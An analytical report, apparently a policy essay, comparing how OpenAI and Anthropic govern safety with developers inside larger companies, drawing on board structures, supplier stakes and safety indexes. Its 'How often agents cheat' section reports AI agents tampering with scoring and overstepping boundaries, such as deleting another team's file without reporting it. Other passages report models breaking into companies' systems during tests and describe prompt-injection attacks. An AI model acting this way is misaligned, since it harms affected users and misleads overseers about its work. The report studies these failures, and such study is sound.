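OpenAI's directors have less discretion on paper than Anthropic's, because the 2025 conditions bar them from weighing profit in safety decisions. State attorneys general also have more reason to watch OpenAI, since a charity controls it. OpenAI therefore has the stricter rule, but only at Anthropic do people with no role in running the business have the power to choose most directors.

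Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's Trust is publicly known to have stopped or delayed a release. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's release in August 2026, and Anthropic postponed a training run in November, but nothing public shows that these bodies ordered the delays. Amodei says Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. This claim is about management's choices and does not show that the board or the Trust could have forced them on an unwilling chief executive.

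The bodies may be active despite the lack of public cases. A committee could privately ask for more tests, and executives might fix a problem early because they expect it to object. This would be much easier to judge if the companies published how many releases the directors had reviewed and how often they had asked for changes. OpenAI has a particular reason to publish these figures, because California alleges that its culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety" and is suing the nonprofit meant to prevent that.

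### Suppliers that own shares and sell rival models

Amazon and Google together held 28 percent of Anthropic when its shares began trading, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Both companies also rent computing power to Anthropic, compete with it, and resell Claude to their cloud customers. Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI.

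| Supplier | Stake | Computing the developer has agreed to buy | Supplier's own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% of Anthropic | At least $110 billion, from May 2026 to April 2036 | Nova |
| Google | 13.4% of Anthropic | At least $121.3 billion, from April 2026 to July 2033 | Gemini |
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI | $250 billion, agreed in October 2025 | MAI |

Amazon holds notes that would raise its stake in Anthropic to 23.6 percent if it converted all of them, but a limit that it has so far chosen not to waive prevents full conversion. Nvidia, whose chips both developers use, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. It bought more stock alongside the public offering, as did several other chip companies and Microsoft.

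Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so neither company can use them to replace a director or order a launch. Their influence comes from selling Anthropic's products and supplying its computing power. Cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies can see some of its pricing, and that when computing power is scarce they may favor themselves or other companies they have invested in. It calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

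The interests of a supplier in this position are hard to predict. If Anthropic delayed a model for safety reasons, Google might lose some resale fees and some of the value of its shares, but Gemini could gain customers. Google would also keep collecting its minimum payments, which Anthropic owes "regardless of actual usage". Google therefore has less reason to rush a Claude release than an owner with no competing product would.

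The contracts may put more pressure on Anthropic than the suppliers do. The minimum payments to Amazon and Google average about $27.5 billion a year over the contracts' terms. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that pace. The two contracts would take roughly 40 percent of that revenue, and Anthropic has other large computing commitments.

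Stopping work would not reduce those bills. The minimum payments come to about $3.2 billion over six weeks, which Anthropic can easily afford with more than $100 billion in hand. It could also use the idle chips to serve customers or do safety research. Anthropic is free to pause for longer, but its contracts would make a two-year pause extremely expensive, especially if customers moved to competitors' newer models.

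Lina Khan, who opened a federal inquiry into such partnerships when she led the FTC, said in November 2026 that the cloud companies' stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about, Lichtenberg reports. The best example of an investor-supplier changing the outcome of a dispute over control is still Microsoft in 2023, when it could offer OpenAI's staff new jobs and the computing power to continue their work. No supplier is publicly known to have used such leverage to force a particular safety decision.

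### The share offerings

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in November 2026, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and expected to raise $81.3 billion. The new stockholders cannot take over the board because of the founders' 50.1 percent vote and the Trust's seats. But they can sell their shares, and a falling share price would make employees poorer and make it more expensive for the company to raise money, which would put pressure on directors who wanted a long delay.

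OpenAI has moved more slowly toward a public offering. In June, when investors valued it at $852 billion, it announced that it had filed confidential paperwork for an offering, but said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". In September, Altman ruled out an offering in 2026. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reports that he called it an "ill-advised moment" because the company had so much safety and alignment work to do.

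The explanation is plausible, since OpenAI was dealing with the Hugging Face attack and had just released its first model rated Critical. But fundraising has also been a problem. By December, OpenAI was aiming to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed less interest than it had expected in a $30 billion plan at a higher valuation. OpenAI has avoided quarterly pressure on its share price by staying private, but it still has to persuade investors.

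A public offering would also force OpenAI to disclose more. In its offering documents, Anthropic disclosed its finding that it had met its AI research threshold, as well as its terms with suppliers. OpenAI's investors and critics have no comparable document.

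## Comparison with developers inside larger companies

OpenAI and Anthropic score better than Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI on most public measures of AI safety, but their lead over Google is small. Google and Meta have also had several of the same lapses. Microsoft is harder to compare because the broadest scorecard does not cover it.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers nine companies. The institute's staff sent each company a survey and collected public documents, news reports and test results on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, each grading only the areas they knew well. They judged every company against the same fixed standards but decided for themselves how much each indicator should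 count. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across the six areas, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0.

| Company | Type | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Standalone | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | Standalone | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Integrated | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | Integrated | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- | D+ |
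| xAI | Integrated since 2026 | 0.65 (F) | D- | D | F |

Anthropic led in five of the six areas. OpenAI led in the other, risk assessment, because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more kinds of outside testers. But OpenAI finished only 0.27 points ahead of Google DeepMind, and the two got the same letter grade in three areas. The gap between Google DeepMind and Meta, both developers inside larger companies, was more than twice as large.

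The other four companies weaken the case for independence. Mistral, a French developer with no parent, came last with 0.33. In China, the standalone developer Z.ai scored 0.88, and Alibaba Cloud, part of a large e-commerce group, scored 0.87.

Whether standalone or integrated developers score higher on average depends on two companies that are hard to classify, xAI and DeepSeek. Elon Musk started xAI as a separate company but has since merged it into his rocket company, SpaceX, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East now calls it SpaceXAI. DeepSeek, which scored 0.47, grew out of a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its research. If xAI counts as integrated and DeepSeek is left out, standalone developers average 1.54 and integrated ones 1.21. If both count as standalone, standalone developers average 1.21 and integrated ones 1.40.

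xAI fell from fourth place to seventh after the December 2025 edition. Reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, or any procedure connecting a dangerous test result to a decision about release. The fall came soon after the merger, but it would be a mistake to blame SpaceX on that basis. xAI already had a D, and this was the first time it had not returned the institute's survey, so reviewers had less evidence in its favor.

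SaferAI, the nonprofit that criticized Anthropic's 2024 policy, rates only companies' written safety frameworks. Its indicators cover how a company identifies risks, whether it turns its tolerance for risk into measurable thresholds, what safeguards it plans, and who is responsible for them. The Future of Life Institute uses these indicators for its safety frameworks grades, but its own experts do the scoring. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI rank in that order. These grades mostly measure the quality of a company's promises, so a company could score well with an excellent framework and then ignore it.

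The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the attack on Hugging Face or the break-ins that other companies disclosed afterwards.

### How often agents cheat

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how AI models behave. One of its tests counts how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary work. Cheating means tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one task, Gray Swan told an agent to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

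Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. A score of 0.8 percent means roughly one cheating run in 125.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
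| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. This is the best evidence in their favor, because it concerns the models' behavior and does not depend on what the companies choose to publish.

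The cheating rates are weaker evidence about corporate structure. Rates for Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, a much wider spread than the gap between Google's best model and Anthropic's. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September, and the newer model cheated less than a third as often, although the company's ownership structure had not changed. Training probably matters more than who owns the developer. The estimates are also rough, with a plausible range for Opus 5.5 of 1.2 to 7.8 percent, almost up to Gemini 4 Neon's score.

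Google does better on another of Gray Swan's tests, which measures resistance to prompt injection. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, to make it work against its user. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, puts the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds at 2.3 percent for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. These were the two best results, with Claude models close behind. OpenAI was ahead again on safeguards against chemical weapons. A single attempt to get around them worked 1.4 percent of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent on Gemini 4 Neon.

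Gray Swan has a conflict of interest. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board, and Fortune (2025) identifies him as chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It says it funds its public tests itself and follows a written conflict-of-interest policy, and it publishes its results for every model. None of this suggests that Gray Swan favored OpenAI, but a result that puts OpenAI first would be more convincing from a tester without ties to it. Anthropic's low cheating scores and Google's lead on prompt injection are less open to suspicion of favoritism.

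### Similar lapses at larger companies

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published no safety report on it for weeks. The first version, published in April, had little detail. OpenAI's reporting on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 was worse, but Google has its parent company's resources and can't plausibly blame the delay on a shortage of money or staff.

| Kind of lapse | Standalone developers | Larger companies |
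|---|---|---|
| Late or missing safety reports | OpenAI: GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Break-ins during tests | OpenAI and Anthropic | Google and Meta |
| Contracts barring criticism | OpenAI and Anthropic, which have mostly dropped them | Meta, which has enforced one |
| Weaker pause promises | OpenAI and Anthropic | Google and Meta |
| Tests on users before safety review | OpenAI's GPT-4, through Microsoft | Microsoft, in India |

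Google and Meta models also broke into other companies' systems during tests, like OpenAI's and Anthropic's. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company. The Indian Express reported in September that Gemini had hacked three, the first known case involving Google's AI. Being part of a larger company did not prevent these break-ins. But the number of victims is a poor guide to how careless each developer was. OpenAI's agents attacked one company on a large scale after staff had seen warnings and restarted the tests.

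Meta may treat critics worse than either OpenAI or Anthropic does. The institute's reviewers thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable but found that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. OpenAI's secret contracts probably covered many more people with knowledge of advanced AI, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have enforced such an agreement against a former employee.

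All four companies, both those with a parent company and those without, have weakened or dropped promises to pause, according to the institute. Stuart Russell, one of its reviewers, said they were planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His statement is too sweeping for OpenAI, which held Astra back for several weeks that summer.

The version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that went live in India before a safety review was reportedly a Microsoft trial on Bing users. The two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board had not approved it. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but did not own it. Microsoft had its own product to improve and could reach the public without waiting for OpenAI to launch anything.

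The trial is one of the few reported cases in which pressure from a partner may have led directly to a skipped safety step. In this case, being a separate company gave OpenAI little protection once a partner had the model. A parent company could have caused the same problem more easily, because it would have had authority over both the product team and the safety reviewers. The public evidence does not show whether anyone at OpenAI knew about the trial in advance or tried to stop it.

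### How openness distorts the record

Most of what outsiders know about safety lapses comes from companies that looked for them and then admitted them. A company that does neither can have a much cleaner record. Suppose two developers test similar models for a year:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 10 | 30 |
| Share the company discovers | 90% | 20% |
| Incidents discovered | 9 | 6 |
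| Share it makes public | All | One-third |
| Incidents the public knows about | 9 | 2 |

Company B has three times as many incidents, but Company A looks more than four times as dangerous. If Company A improved its monitoring and discovered its last undetected incident, its public record would get worse.

Differences in how thoroughly companies search for lapses and how much public scrutiny they receive probably affect this comparison. Anthropic found its four break-ins only because it searched old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. A developer that has reported none may have had none or may never have searched. OpenAI and Anthropic also have many former employees who speak publicly about safety, and reporters follow both companies closely because they promised so much.

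Outside assessors add to the imbalance. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's embedded assessors. They will probably find problems that would go unnoticed at a developer that kept them out. It would be unreasonable to count all of those problems against OpenAI without considering how many similar ones remain hidden elsewhere.

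Government testing can have the same effect. The UK's AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to find cases in which models broke the rules of its hacking tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates only for OpenAI and Anthropic models, including 12.6 percent of 475 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Several Google and xAI models cheated far more in Gray Swan's test, but someone who saw only The Next Web's figures might conclude that the problem was peculiar to the two standalone developers.

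Counts of cheating also depend on the tool used to detect it. The UK institute calls its figures lower-bound estimates because its monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly warns that its figures show what its review tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

Openness raises a company's grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, because information sharing is one of the six areas graded. One of the ten indicators in that area is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B-. A secretive company may therefore do badly in the index and still have a short list of known lapses. Using both the index and the known lapses helps, but their biases do not necessarily cancel out.

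A fairer comparison would use rates from similar searches. Anthropic's figure of six break-ins in 141,006 runs is more useful than a bare count because another developer could search a comparable set of tests. But both developers would have to agree on what counts as a break-in and let outsiders check the searches. The Decoder also reports the UK institute's warning that cheating could do more harm as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often. A low rate in a very capable model could therefore be more worrying than a higher rate in a weak one.

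### Too few companies and different founders

Even with perfect records, there would be only a handful of American companies to compare. In the institute's index, the two standalone developers finished ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta. If the order of the four were random, those two would take the top two places one time in six. If xAI were included as an integrated developer, the chance would be one in ten. Because this result could so easily happen by luck, it is weak evidence about the effect of ownership, and the companies also differ in other ways.

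The most obvious difference is in the founders. OpenAI and Anthropic had safety-minded founders and early recruits, so they might have had stronger safety practices than Meta under any form of ownership. DeepMind's founders also took the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously, years before they sold the company to Google. The three highest-ranked developers therefore all began with leaders who cared about the problem, including DeepMind, which now has a parent company.

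But the founders' concerns cannot explain everything. Musk helped start OpenAI partly because he feared AI, yet xAI, which he founded later, has a failing grade. A founder's worries may have little effect if the company hires few safety staff or gives them no authority over releases.

DeepMind is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, since it was independent until Google bought it in 2014. But it had no product like ChatGPT then, and nobody was publishing frontier safety frameworks, so we can infer little from its early practices about what it would do today without Google.

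### Whether a parent's money slows the race

A parent company with a steady income can let its AI lab delay releases. The best evidence is Google's behavior before ChatGPT. Google had built a capable chatbot called LaMDA by 2021 but did not open it to the public as a general chatbot. Soon after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, had told staff that the company had more reputation to lose than a startup and needed to move more carefully. Google's search business was very profitable, so it did not need revenue from a chatbot.

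Anthropic also held back its first model that year, so a developer didn't need a parent company to be cautious. But Anthropic was small and had few customers, so its decision is weaker evidence about how a standalone developer behaves once it owes tens of billions of dollars for computing power.

Google stopped waiting in February 2023 and announced its chatbot, Bard, the same week Microsoft launched a version of Bing that used OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance", referring to Google. Microsoft, like Google, had plenty of income, and used it to speed up the race.

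Google's income may explain both its caution and its haste. Google could wait while search was secure, but once chatbots threatened to replace search, it had a large business to defend and enough money to compete. A rich parent company therefore probably slows a lab when the technology could damage the reputation of its main business, and hurries it when a rival's technology could take that business away.

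A parent company can also refuse to give its lab more control over safety decisions. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure, and that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind's leaders had wanted more independence for research they considered sensitive. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which body inside Google could stop a release without executives' agreement. The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic have at least the formal power to do so.

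Critics of OpenAI argue that this formal power is worth little because a company without a parent still has to satisfy investors. *OpenAI Report Card*, which appeared a year after the company's restructuring, objects that nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business. Those nine are supposed to put the mission first while seeking a higher valuation for the company. The critics concede that OpenAI met the minimum requirements of its agreement with California when it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board. Their argument is strongest on financial pressure but weaker as a case for a parent company, whose directors would have similar reasons to seek profit and no charity overseeing them.

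Another view is that weak regulation matters more than ownership. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, gave this explanation for the industry's poor grades when Fortune (2025) interviewed him about the previous edition. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) likewise describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have put a durable alternative in place. The institute campaigns for regulation, so Tegmark has an interest in this explanation, but the evidence fits it well. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind had said they could support slowing down if their competitors did the same, but none had promised to go first.

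The same explanation accounts much less well for the differences between companies. Meta and Anthropic operate under the same American laws, but Meta's score in the index is half of Anthropic's.
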